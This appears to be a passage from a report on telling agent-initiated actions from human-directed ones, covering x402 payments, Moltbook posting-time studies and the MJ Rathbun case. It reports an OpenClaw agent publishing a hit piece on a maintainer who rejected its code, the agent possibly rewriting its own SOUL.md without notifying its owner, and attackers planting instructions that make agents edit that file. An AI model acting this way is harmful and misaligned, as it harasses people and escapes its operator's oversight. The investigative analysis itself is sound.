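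Such volume is cheap to generate because the facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at roughly $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Services can also benefit from it, since public rankings order them by number of transactions. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, although some of the big groups were winding down around the same time.

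The usual signs of wash trading are payments at regular intervals, repeated amounts and wallets funded from a single source. These signs don't work well for AI agents, because a legitimate agent that pays $0.001 for each weather report, using a wallet its provider fills, shows all of them. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group. By that test, independent purchases were worth between $187,861, the amount from outside payers that demonstrably reached an advertised service, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove fictitious.

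Even an independent purchase need not involve an AI agent, since a person's script can buy data from a stranger. The test for independence also excludes payments between agents in the same operator's group. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) removed suspicious flows from $52.7 million of x402 payments on three networks, which left $25.6 million. He attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder to agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells tools for monitoring blockchains.

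For the higher figure, Hodge counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount, assuming that an agent tries different products while a script repeats one purchase. For the lower figure, he also required activity over several months and either registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. He concedes that this method would mistake single-purpose agents for scripts. It could also mistake a script for an agent if the script bought several products at different prices. The true share could therefore fall outside his range, but no one has yet produced a sounder one.

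### On-chain facts that do help

Blockchains are more useful for showing what an agent could not have done. Allen and colleagues describe them as systems designed to ensure that programs run correctly, so a rule in a smart contract binds everyone who uses it. If the picture-buying agent keeps its money in a contract that blocks any payment above 10 USDC, anyone who can read the contract's code can conclude that neither the model nor the operator could have made a larger payment from it. A limit in the agent's instructions doesn't give this assurance, because the model may ignore it and the operator may edit it.

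An investigator also has to check who can change the contract. If one address can raise the limit or replace the code, the limit holds only as long as the owner of that address does not change it. The ledger records past changes with their dates, which helps to establish which rules applied on the day of a payment.

Multi-signature rules can disprove a claim that an agent spends money alone. If a contract requires two of three keys and the agent's program has one, someone or something else approved every payment. The ledger usually shows which keys signed and when, but not whether a person held the second key. If the second signature always follows the first within a second, it probably comes from another program. A single signature doesn't prove that one key-holder was enough, because some wallets divide a key among several parties who together produce one ordinary signature. Proving that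 only the agent could have signed requires evidence from outside the blockchain, such as from secure hardware.

Funding records are the most direct way to check claims that an agent supports itself financially. If an operator announces that an agent made $1,000 in a month, the wallet's incoming transfers show which addresses paid it, and an investigator can then look up who funded those addresses. If $900 came from wallets that the operator had filled the week before, most of the agent's income was the operator's own money.

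A shared source of money isn't enough to support that conclusion. Companies that manage wallets for customers often fund thousands of them from one account, so Ling and colleagues don't treat common funding as proof of common control. Money that returns to the original funder is stronger evidence, because a seller in an ordinary sale has no reason to send the proceeds to whoever financed the buyer. Exchanges mix their customers' funds, so money often can't be traced past them, as happened with some of the Zerebro money.

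## Inferring human involvement from posting times: the Moltbook studies

A busy social media account provides hundreds of timestamps to study, far more than a wallet that pays once a week. If a timer starts an agent's runs, the agent should post at fairly even intervals. A person prompts an agent when it suits them, and not while asleep. Researchers used this difference to estimate which agents on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, had acted without prompting. Their method provides evidence for the trigger entry on the record sheet.

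### How posts reached Moltbook

An owner set up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, linked it to a Twitter account and told it to join the site. After that, a post or comment could arrive in several ways:

- The heartbeat woke the agent, which read the site and decided whether to write something.
- Another user mentioned the agent, and the mention started a run at once.
- The owner told the agent to post, with or without saying what.
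- The owner sent text straight to the site with the agent's API key, the access code that identified the agent. This needed no language model at all.
- A stranger did the same with a key that belonged to someone else.

In the site's first days, anyone with some technical skill could use the last route. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a database that held 1.5 million of these keys and that outsiders could read and change. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, an intruder could take over any account with a single request. The site has since fixed the fault.

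*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how closely agents resemble their owners, states, based on the site's documentation, that people could not write posts directly. Moltbook was meant to work that way, but nothing enforced the restriction. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), found no mechanism for checking whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

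Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the ratio is a poor guide to who was posting. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that Nagli had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those, the average for everyone else falls to about 29 agents each.

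Most registered agents also never posted. Luo and colleagues counted 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, of which 17,745 had a linked Twitter account. These numbers are close to Wiz's count of owners, so a typical agent that posted may well have been its owner's only posting agent. The number of owners doesn't show who wrote or prompted the posts, because even an agent that acts entirely alone has an owner.

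### Li's measure of regular posting

The best-known attempt to separate the two kinds of activity came out within three weeks of the site's launch. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an author's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose one agent's gaps are 3, 4 and 5 hours, and another's are 1, 1 and 10 hours. The mean is 4 hours for both. The standard deviations are 0.8 and 4.2 hours, so the CoVs are 0.2 and 1.06.

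Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so Li expected agents on a heartbeat to have a low CoV. Li took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed. Li left out comments, since many of them are replies to something that has just happened, and ignored gaps of less than a second as duplicates.

By 10 February the site had 55,932 authors, but only 9,838 had written the five posts that Li required for classification. Li classified 15.3% of those as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. These two groups make up 2.7% and 9.6% of all authors, and 82% of all authors had posted too little to classify.

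An earlier analysis in Li's paper required only three posts per author and put 26.5% of 7,807 authors in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced one. Part of the difference between the two analyses is probably due to the number of gaps, which limits how high the CoV can go. Without the usual correction for small samples, the CoV of m gaps cannot exceed √(m − 1). Three posts give two gaps, so the limit is 1 (or 1.41 with the correction). Authors with longer records can reach higher CoVs, and so can look more human. Li also found that extending the study from ten days to fourteen cut the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because some authors no longer looked regular.

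Some of the paper's conflicts arise because it presents both analyses. Li says in a note that the work relied heavily on AI coding tools, took under three weeks and may still contain errors.

### Testing the thresholds on simple agents

Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, with no person involved. The gap between two posts is four hours multiplied by the number of wakings until the next post. That number has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

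CoV = √(1 − p)

The four hours cancel out, so the result is the same for any fixed timer.

| Share of wakings on which the agent posts | Expected CoV | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Autonomous |
| 90% | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 75% | 0.50 | Borderline |
| 50% | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 25% | 0.87 | Mixed |
| 10% | 0.95 | Mixed |

An agent must therefore post on more than 75% of its wakings to count as autonomous. An agent on a heartbeat has few decisions to make, and one of them is whether to post, yet if it often decides not to, it isn't classified as autonomous. If it posts on only 10% of its wakings, its timing is hard to tell from that of posts that arrive completely at random, which have a CoV of 1. With only a handful of posts, chance could easily push its measured CoV past the threshold for "human-influenced".

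Posting more than once per waking has a similar effect. If an agent wakes every four hours and publishes two posts a few seconds apart, its gaps alternate between almost nothing and almost four hours. The CoV is then about 1, even though the agent wakes exactly on schedule.

An interruption distorts the CoV more. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent that posts every time it wakes, with twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, would have a mean gap of 5.9 hours (124/21), a standard deviation of 8.5 hours and a CoV of 1.44. That would classify it as "human-influenced" even though no human was involved.

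A longer record doesn't correct this agent's label. With n gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, the CoV is 10√n/(n + 11), which is above 1 for every n from 2 to 76. Fourteen days, less the outage, leave room for about 73 four-hour gaps. Every agent that posted every four hours before and after the outage would therefore have received the wrong label, unless Li removed the outage from the gaps. The paper describes removing gaps of under a second but not this one. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), another study of Moltbook, found a 41.7-hour break in the site's timeline and avoided the problem by looking for a four-hour rhythm only in the longest unbroken stretch.

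Li's other results fit this explanation. When calculated separately for short periods after the restart, the autonomous share was 47.9% for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Short periods also contain fewer posts per author, which tends to lower the CoV, so the outage may account for only part of the difference.

A human can just as easily be misclassified as an autonomous agent. A person can write 42 posts on a Sunday and have a script publish one every four hours for a week. The CoV would be close to zero, so the account would be classified as autonomous although no AI took part. Li concedes that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts, but elsewhere argues that keeping up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes sustained effort. That is true of posting by hand, but a scheduling program can do it with one line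 of settings.

The agents in the autonomous group also probably weren't following the four-hour cycle. Their median output was 11.3 posts a day, while an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit makes only six. Many must have been on a different timer. Luo and colleagues give OpenClaw's default interval as 30 minutes, which owners could change.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

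Li could not check the labels directly, having no list of agents known to be prompted or unprompted. The main support for them comes from the shutdown. When Moltbook restarted, the old access codes no longer worked, and owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had a CoV above 1.0, compared with 36.9% of authors overall. Li concluded that agents run by people had returned first and that the CoV does separate them from the rest.

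A simpler explanation is that the order of return reflects how closely owners were watching the site. If every agent needed its owner to enter a new code, the first agents to return were those whose owners noticed the restart quickly. An enthusiast who checks the site every hour may own an agent that nobody ever prompts, while a person who writes all of an agent's posts may have been away for the weekend.

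The outage gap alone may also have produced the result. An agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of nearly two days in its record, which is enough to raise an otherwise perfectly regular agent's CoV above 1.0. The overall figure of 36.9% includes many agents that posted on only one side of the shutdown and have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look irregular in this comparison even if people prompted none of them. Recalculating the CoV using only posts from before the shutdown would show whether the gap explains the result.

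Li also gives two incompatible accounts of what happened. In most of the paper, agents run by people come back first, while agents on a heartbeat wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the passage on short periods, heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the agents run by people. Li uses this to explain the high autonomous share of 47.9%. The time spans differ (six hours and three days), so both percentages could be correct. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether heartbeat agents needed new codes, and the paper counts both as support for the method.

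The dates also need correcting. Li says the site went offline at about 17:35 on 31 January and returned at about 13:25 on 3 February, Universal Time, which is almost 68 hours, not 44. Another passage says it went offline on 1 February. That would make the outage just under 44 hours and agrees much better with the gap that *Fast Response or Silence* found, so the start date is more likely to be the error. Li's comparisons define "before the breach" as before 17:35 on 31 January, so if the site stayed up for another day, they leave out one of its busiest periods. Even the shorter outage doesn't fit all the data, since Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down.

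Other evidence for the labels is weak. In the earlier analysis, irregular authors were somewhat more likely to have an owner with no Twitter followers (28.5% of the most irregular group, against 18.3% of the most regular), and their posts scored higher on a scale of suspected human influence. In the later analysis, markers in the text were not significantly associated with timing. The abstract describes the signals as converging, but the discussion says that they don't and that validation must depend on the shutdown.

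### Where six viral themes began

Li's most widely reported finding was that people, not agents, were responsible for the posts that had alarmed the public. For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, classified its author by CoV, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share of content | Li's verdict |
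|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| A secret language | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

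None of the themes began with an author in the autonomous group. This is weak evidence, because Li could classify only four of the six first authors, and 15.3% of all classifiable authors were in that group. If the four were a random draw from the classifiable authors, the chance that none was autonomous would be (1 − 0.153)⁴, or 51%. With the earlier analysis's share of 26.5%, it would be 29%.

The keywords were also broad. They included "awareness" and "existence" for consciousness, and "obsolete" and "humans are" for hostility to humans. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Its author may have had no part in the posts that spread a few days later. Li took the post's sophistication as a sign of careful human writing, but this argument is weak because language models produce such essays easily.

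A theme's decline after the restart doesn't show that humans prompted it either. Use of the phrase "my human" fell nearly fourfold, yet Li attributes the phrase to wording in the site's own instructions to agents. Crazes also fade on their own. Under Li's rules, however, a theme that fell by more than half could count as likely human-seeded regardless of the timing of its first author's posts, and hostility to humans was classified as likely human-seeded on this basis.

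The consciousness case has a further problem. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of how agents describe themselves, examined 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments with very precise timestamps. It lists an early post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere" by an agent called Dominus, which therefore appears to have written the first post in Li's consciousness case. The same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one.

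Nobody types that fast, so a program submitted the comment. But few language models write that fast either, which suggests that both comments were ready before the program sent them. We therefore can't tell from the gap who or what wrote the text, or whether a person had asked for it. Lewis accepts that the timing of Dominus's best-known post on consciousness proves nothing about automation. The same account can have an irregular posting record and a burst of machine-speed comments, and neither is enough to establish what prompted a particular post.

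### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Timing works better for finding accounts that act together. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4% of the comments Li had collected up to 5 February (131,399 of 405,707). Almost all of their comments with readable times came on 5 February, when the four accounts published 118,199 comments, an average of one every 0.7 seconds.

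There were 877 posts on which at least two of the four accounts commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. These short gaps point to coordination because the accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a post. Four unrelated scripts might also comment this close together if each responded as soon as a post appeared.

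Li goes further and attributes all four accounts to one person. The accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which gives some reason for doubt. They scored 0.157 on a measure of how similar an author's comments are to one another, against 0.258 for other authors. Li acknowledges that this counts against a single operator, and suggests a bot farm with many different prompts.

The speed shows that programs triggered the comments. Somebody presumably set those programs up to flood the site, and a language model may have written every word. The record sheet would then list "system" for the trigger and possibly for the drafts, and "person" for the goal and the configuration.

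The four accounts' one-third share of the comments also applies only to those first days. Moltbook had 3.86 million comments by 10 February, and Li collected 11.6% of them. The four accounts nearly stopped commenting after 5 February, so their share of the total was probably under 4%.

### Why the estimates of human posting differ

Published estimates of human involvement on Moltbook range from under a tenth to two thirds, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook*, for instance, analyzed the wording of popular posts but not their timing.

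| Source | What it counted as human | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Authors with a CoV above 1.0 | 9,838 authors with at least five posts | 54.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, CoV test | Agents with a CoV above 1.0 | 10,659 agents matched to owners | 20.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, four-sign test | Agents with at least three of four suspicious timing patterns | The same 10,659 | 8.8% |
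| Propensity Labs | Posts whose style looked human | The 1,000 most popular posts | About 67% |

Luo and colleagues took their CoV threshold from Li, and the gap between their 20.1% and Li's 54.8% is mostly due to a difference in the denominator. A CoV needs at least three posts, and only 4,197 of the 10,659 agents had that many. Agents with fewer posts passed by default. The test flagged 2,142 agents, which is 20.1% of the whole sample but 51% of those it could assess. The agreement between 51% and 54.8% adds no support for the labels, because both figures rely on the same threshold and would share its errors.

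The test's four signs were few posts between midnight and 8 am in New York, more than 12 hours of silence at a stretch, very uneven hourly activity, and more than 90% of posts at a weekend. It flagged 942 agents. Using New York time for everyone is a weakness, because midnight to 8 am there is 1 pm to 9 pm in Singapore. People posting by hand from Singapore in the afternoon are counted as active overnight, which can make them seem automated.

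The weekend sign is also doubtful because the data cover only the site's first week, which contained a single weekend, when interest surged. An agent that joined on that Saturday and had posted three times by Sunday night met this criterion whether or not a human was controlling it.

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether agents resembled their owners because the owners were secretly posting themselves. They weren't trying to measure how much of Moltbook was human. Of 37 significant similarities, 36 remained when they dropped the 942 agents, and 32 when they dropped the 2,142. Their finding therefore doesn't depend on the agents these tests flagged, though it could still be affected by people the tests missed, including everyone who posted only once or twice.

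The estimate of two thirds is based on the text of the posts rather than their timing. Propensity Labs asked a language model to judge each post by its style, structure, emotional authenticity and specific detail, and gave that judgement 70% of the weight. The other 30% went to text statistics, such as how much sentence length varied. This result concerns who wrote the words, whereas Li's concerns what started the agent's run, so they could both be right. If a person told an agent to "post something about freedom" and left the writing to the model, Li's method should find human influence, while a perfect judge of style should find an AI author.

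Propensity Labs used popular posts, which may differ from less popular ones, and reported no test on posts of known authorship. It did warn that people could have published AI-written text or given agents very specific prompts.

Writing style is especially unreliable evidence of who wrote a Moltbook post. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent asked to post there will write something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction ideas about AI, since its training data contained plenty of both. A model imitating Reddit users may well read like a person, and a person pretending to be an AI will use the same science-fiction ideas. The two studies interpret those ideas in opposite ways. Propensity Labs judged one prominent account to be probably an AI partly because it wrote about whether it was real and about "cognitive cycles", while Li's scale of human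 influence adds points for a heavily performed AI identity, so at least one of these rules must often be wrong.

### What timing can establish

Lewis accepts that a regular heartbeat is a useful sign of automation across a large population, but objects to reading irregular timing as a sign of a person: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An agent may run off schedule because another user mentioned it, an outside event triggered it, the site limited its requests and it had to retry, or its owner closed the laptop or ran out of credit. It may also wake on time and decide not to post.

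*Form Without Function* (2026) gives a large-scale counterexample. It examined the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still running near the end of its data, counting posts and comments together. All but one had irregular timing, with a CoV well above 0.7. Yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts were plainly automated. Programs, like people, often work in bursts followed by silence, which gives a high CoV.

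The first half of Lewis's claim also needs qualifying. Posts on the exact half-hour, day and night for a week, can show that a timer published them, but not who wrote them, as the case of the person with 42 posts and a script illustrates. Volume is better evidence of authorship. An agent called eudaemon_0 produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Many of the comments were several hundred characters long, and some were less than a thousandth of a second apart. No one could have written all of that by hand, but a person could still have dictated any one of the posts, including the one that became famous.

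*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of misleading signals in online markets, borrows Li's idea but makes a more cautious claim. It treats regular timing only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior", which could describe a script as well as an AI agent.

A better test for a timer is whether posts cluster at the same point in a repeating cycle, rather than how much the gaps between them vary. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours from midnight, and posts at midnight, 4 am, 4 pm and 8 pm. The gaps are 4, 12 and 4 hours, with a CoV of 0.57, so Li's method gives "mixed", even though every post falls on a multiple of four hours after midnight. *Fast Response or Silence* used this kind of test with a four-hour cycle. Skipped wakings don't affect the result, and neither does an outage if the timer keeps to the same clock times afterwards.

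The test works best on one agent at a time, because pooling agents whose timers started at different moments obscures each one's schedule. An investigator also has to know the length of the cycle or search for it, and a search through many possible lengths will eventually find a pattern by chance. For the invented account with 1,000 posts, the test could show that a timer started most of them and identify the few off-schedule posts to look up in the log.

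## Tracing influence that comes before the agent acts

Suppose the operator of the 1,000-post account adds one line to its instructions, "Mention our token whenever you can", and leaves for a month. A timer starts every run, the model writes every post, and nobody selects or approves anything. The posting times would look automatic, and the count of human interventions would be zero. The account would still advertise the operator's token all month, because the program puts that line into every model call.

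### The files behind every model call

OpenClaw, the program behind many Moltbook agents, keeps most of an agent's configuration in plain text files. Lewis and Li describe the main ones.

| File | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Character, values and manner of speaking | The operator, often starting from a default text, though the agent can edit it |
| HEARTBEAT.md | What to do at each waking | Usually the operator |
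| MEMORY.md | A compressed history of the agent's work and conversations | Often the agent |
| SKILL.md for Moltbook | How to use the site, how often to visit and what to post about | Moltbook |

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of harmful posts on Moltbook, argues that people use such files to decide what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. It calls the agents "directed personas". The term fits the token-advertising account well, but 10a Labs did not measure how much the files changed what agents did.

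It also calls the files human-written, which is only partly true. Lewis notes that agents often compress their own memory files, and that an attacker can get an agent to edit SOUL.md by planting instructions in something it reads. A single SOUL.md may therefore mix default text with lines from the operator, the model and an attacker, and only a dated history of edits can separate them.

Owners also influence their agents without meaning to. An OpenClaw agent has an ongoing conversation with its owner and may have access to the owner's documents. An owner who asks for help with a tax letter and then complains that the draft is too polite has given the agent a fact and a preference, and both may appear later in the agent's posts.

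Luo and colleagues found signs of this in the agents' posts. They had a language model check 44,588 posts for personal information about owners that was missing from the agents' public descriptions. About 35% of the agents had disclosed such information, most often about the owner's work. One agent described the report it delivered every morning, which included the weather for the owner's children, Norwegian news and the ranking of the owner's skiing app. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand and found that 12% were false alarms. They could not check whether the disclosures were true, and the agents may have taken some from private instruction files or made them up.

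### Topics suggested by the platform

Moltbook's SKILL.md included suggestions that agents share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about life as an agent. Li searched 226,938 posts for phrases that matched these suggestions and found them in 5,585, or 2.46%. The matching posts averaged 38.16 upvotes, 4.9 times the 7.74 average for other posts. By these figures, the matching posts received about 11% of all upvotes, so a reader who saw only popular posts would see the suggested topics far more often than they occurred overall.

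The 2.46% is a rough measure of the file's influence. Li's search phrases included "stuck on" and "being an AI", so the search counted agents that wrote about being stuck on a bug without any prompting from the file. It also missed agents that followed the file's suggestions in different words. The phrase "my human", which Li also attributes to the file, appeared in 17.2% of content before the site's shutdown. If Li is right about where the phrase came from, the file influenced many more posts than the topic search found.

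The upvotes also don't show that following a suggestion made a post popular. Li's scoring marked 16.6% of the matching posts as promotional, compared with 52.5% of the others, so much of the gap in upvotes may reflect a dislike of advertising. Agents vote on Moltbook too, and many of the voters had presumably loaded the same file.

An owner may not know about these suggestions. Even when the owner did nothing to prompt a post on a suggested topic, the idea may not have come from the model, so the configuration entry on the record sheet should name the platform as well as the operator.

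### How closely agents resembled their owners

If owners influence agents in advance, an agent should resemble its owner more than it resembles other people. Luo and colleagues tested this on 10,659 agent-owner pairs, comparing each agent's Moltbook posts with up to ten of its owner's tweets. They measured 43 features of the text, covering topics, moral and political values, emotion and style.

For each feature, they measured the rank correlation between owners and agents. For example, they ranked the owners by how much they wrote about cryptocurrency, ranked the agents the same way, and measured how well the two orders agreed. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features, but it was small. The median was 0.067, and the highest was 0.174, for the share of capital letters. Cryptocurrency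 was close behind at 0.166. Even for capital letters, an owner's rank accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranks (0.174 squared).

The true resemblance may be stronger, because a few tweets are little evidence of what a person is like and the median agent had posted only twice. Luo and colleagues compare their results with a range of 0.10 to 0.15 for one person's style on two platforms. But the 2011 article they cite for this range studied dialogue in film scripts, so the comparison needs a better source.

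Agents on Moltbook and their owners tend to write about AI, which could make any agent look a little like any owner. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues shuffled the agent-owner pairs 10,000 times. All 37 features matched more closely in the real pairs than in the shuffled ones, so agents resemble their own owners more than they resemble other owners.

Finding out how the resemblance arose is harder. About half the agents had no public description, or "bio", and among these agents 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant, with a median across all features of 0.074. This shows that the bio isn't the only source of the resemblance, but not that these agents were "without explicit configuration", as the abstract describes them. An agent writes its bio when it registers, drawing on private files, so an agent with no bio may still have a long and detailed SOUL.md.

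Luo and colleagues also found that pairs who were alike in one respect, such as emotion, tended to be alike in others, such as style. They think this favours gradual influence through everyday conversation, since an owner writing instructions might specify only one or two traits. But a single file can set tone, opinions and vocabulary, and they concede they cannot rule this out.

Some other explanations remain open:

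- **Shared language.** The word lists are in English, and for most features the researchers removed characters outside the basic Latin set. An owner and an agent who both write in Chinese would score near zero on many features together. None of the steps used to build the sample restricts it to one language. Writing in the owner's language is a form of influence, but a trivial one.
- **Influence in the other direction.** The introduction states that the owners' tweets came before the agents, but the description of the data contradicts this. The researchers collected the latest tweets on 7 February, after the agents' posts, so an owner who had spent the week tweeting about the agent would look similar to it.
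- **Dictated posts.** Owners may have written or requested some of the posts without the timing tests catching them.

Luo and colleagues describe their conclusion as "one of consistency, not proof". A correlation across thousands of pairs also can't show whether an owner influenced any one post. To determine that, an investigator needs the agent's own files.

### MJ Rathbun's published configuration

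Some of those files became public in February 2026, after an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had used an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal. He explained, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), that the project required any new code to involve a human who understood the changes.

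Willison (2026) reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to the Longterm Wiki, the post appeared about 30 to 40 minutes after the closure. The post was about 1,100 words long.

Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator then came forward anonymously, called the agent a "social experiment" and released its SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reproduced on the blog. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and never let humans or AI intimidate it. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its rules was "Don't be an asshole".

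| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of GitHub activity at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack 8 hours in | A program was running the account | Whether the operator sent it a message in those hours |
| Long posts in quick succession, with invented facts and typical AI phrasing | A model wrote the attack | What the prompt asked for |
| The released SOUL.md, and a shorter matching copy on the agent's blog | The agent may have had a combative configuration | Whether this was the version in force that day, and who wrote each line |
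| The operator's account | The agent had standing orders and little supervision | Whether the operator requested or approved the attack |

The two copies of SOUL.md are not independent, because the operator could also publish on the agent's blog.

The operator's account is most believable where it is unflattering. The operator admits telling the agent to blog often and answer comments on its code, replying "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment, and leaving it to run with very little supervision. The denials are weaker evidence because they protect the operator. In a passage denying any part in the attack, the operator also writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission as written, though a "not" is probably missing.

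Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are a careful observer's judgments, not calculations. He supported the last possibility by citing a finding that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. That figure appears to be Li's 54.8%, which measured irregular timing, not impersonation.

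Even if the agent acted without direction, it is unclear who made it combative. Some lines in SOUL.md contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human writer, while others resemble AI text. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say which version of the model had added or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator assumed the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook. Instructions in the file invited the agent to rewrite it but required it to tell the user about changes. If the operator's guess is right, either the agent broke that rule or the operator missed the notice.

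Shambaugh had asked to see the history of SOUL.md. But the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Dated copies of the file may survive, because OpenClaw sends it with every model call and the companies that served the models may have kept those calls. The operator had switched between several companies, so none of them would have the whole history.

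The record sheet can list "system" for who drafted the attack. Who set its goal and who approved it remain "unknown", though the evidence leans towards the agent having acted alone. The operator had the power to stop the agent but kept it running for six days after the attack.

### Rerunning the agent without the instruction

An experiment can measure how much a line of configuration influences an agent's action. The investigator restores the agent to its state just before the action, runs it many times, then removes or replaces the line and repeats the runs. If the action occurs in a share p₁ of the runs with the original line and p₀ of the runs without it, the line raised the action's probability by p₁ − p₀.

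In a hypothetical case, a coding agent whose file contains the lines "Never back down" and "Answer critics in public" has published an attack on someone who rejected its code. The investigator runs the agent 200 times with each version of the file, using the same rejection message every time.

| Version of the file | Runs with an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 12% |
| Without "Never back down" | 22 | 11% |
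| Without "Answer critics in public" | 21 | 10.5% |
| Without either line | 4 | 2% |
| Software's default file | 3 | 1.5% |

Removing either line alone barely changes the attack rate, because the other line still has nearly the same effect. The rate drops substantially only when both are removed, so an investigator who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that the file had no influence. Together, the lines raise the rate from 2% to 12%, an increase of 10 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If the lines never prevent an attack that would otherwise have happened, they account for (12 − 2)/12, or 83%, of the attacks under the original file.

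This agent's operator made an attack six times as likely but did not order one, since the agent refrained in 88% of the runs. If the file had a line such as "Write a hostile post about anyone who rejects your code", the agent might attack in 190 of 200 runs, and it would then be carrying out an order. If the attack rate stayed at 12% no matter what the investigator removed from the file, the cause would have to be something else, such as the model, the agent's memory or the wording of the rejection.

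The 24 runs need the same version of the model and the same memory. They also need a sealed copy of the websites involved, so that no real person is attacked. The investigator should define what counts as an attack beforehand and have people judge the posts without knowing which file produced them.

Detecting rare actions takes far more runs. If an agent attacks in one of every thousand runs on average, 200 runs have an 82% chance of including no attack. Such an action can still happen in public because thousands of agents are running, and people hear only about the one that misbehaves.

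Nobody can repeat MJ Rathbun's case exactly, because the server has been deleted and the mixture of models is unknown. A researcher could still simulate the rejection with several models, giving each the released SOUL.md in some runs and OpenClaw's default in others. That would show whether the released file can make such attacks more likely, but not whether it caused this one.

The same method could test the influence of everyday conversation, which Luo and colleagues could only infer. A researcher could swap the memory files of two agents that have the same model and SOUL.md. If talk of cryptocurrency moved with the memory file, the owner's past conversations would be the likely source.

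### Whether a briefed agent is less autonomous

A configured goal shouldn't disqualify an agent from being autonomous. Every agent has some configuration, so a definition that excluded configured agents would exclude all of them. For comparison, suppose a manager asks an employee to win back lapsed customers and gives her a budget. She plans a campaign, writes the letters and sends them. Most people would say she did this on her own initiative, although the manager chose the aim.

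The comparison has limits, because an operator has more power over an agent than a manager has over an employee. The employee brought her own habits and interests to the job, and she can object or resign. An operator can write the agent's character, erase its memory and replace the model overnight.

MJ Rathbun's account argued the opposite in a comment that Shambaugh reproduced on The Shamblog. According to the comment, a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The operator disproved this within days by deleting the server. Shambaugh also thought the comment was confused because it implied that the agent had deployed itself.

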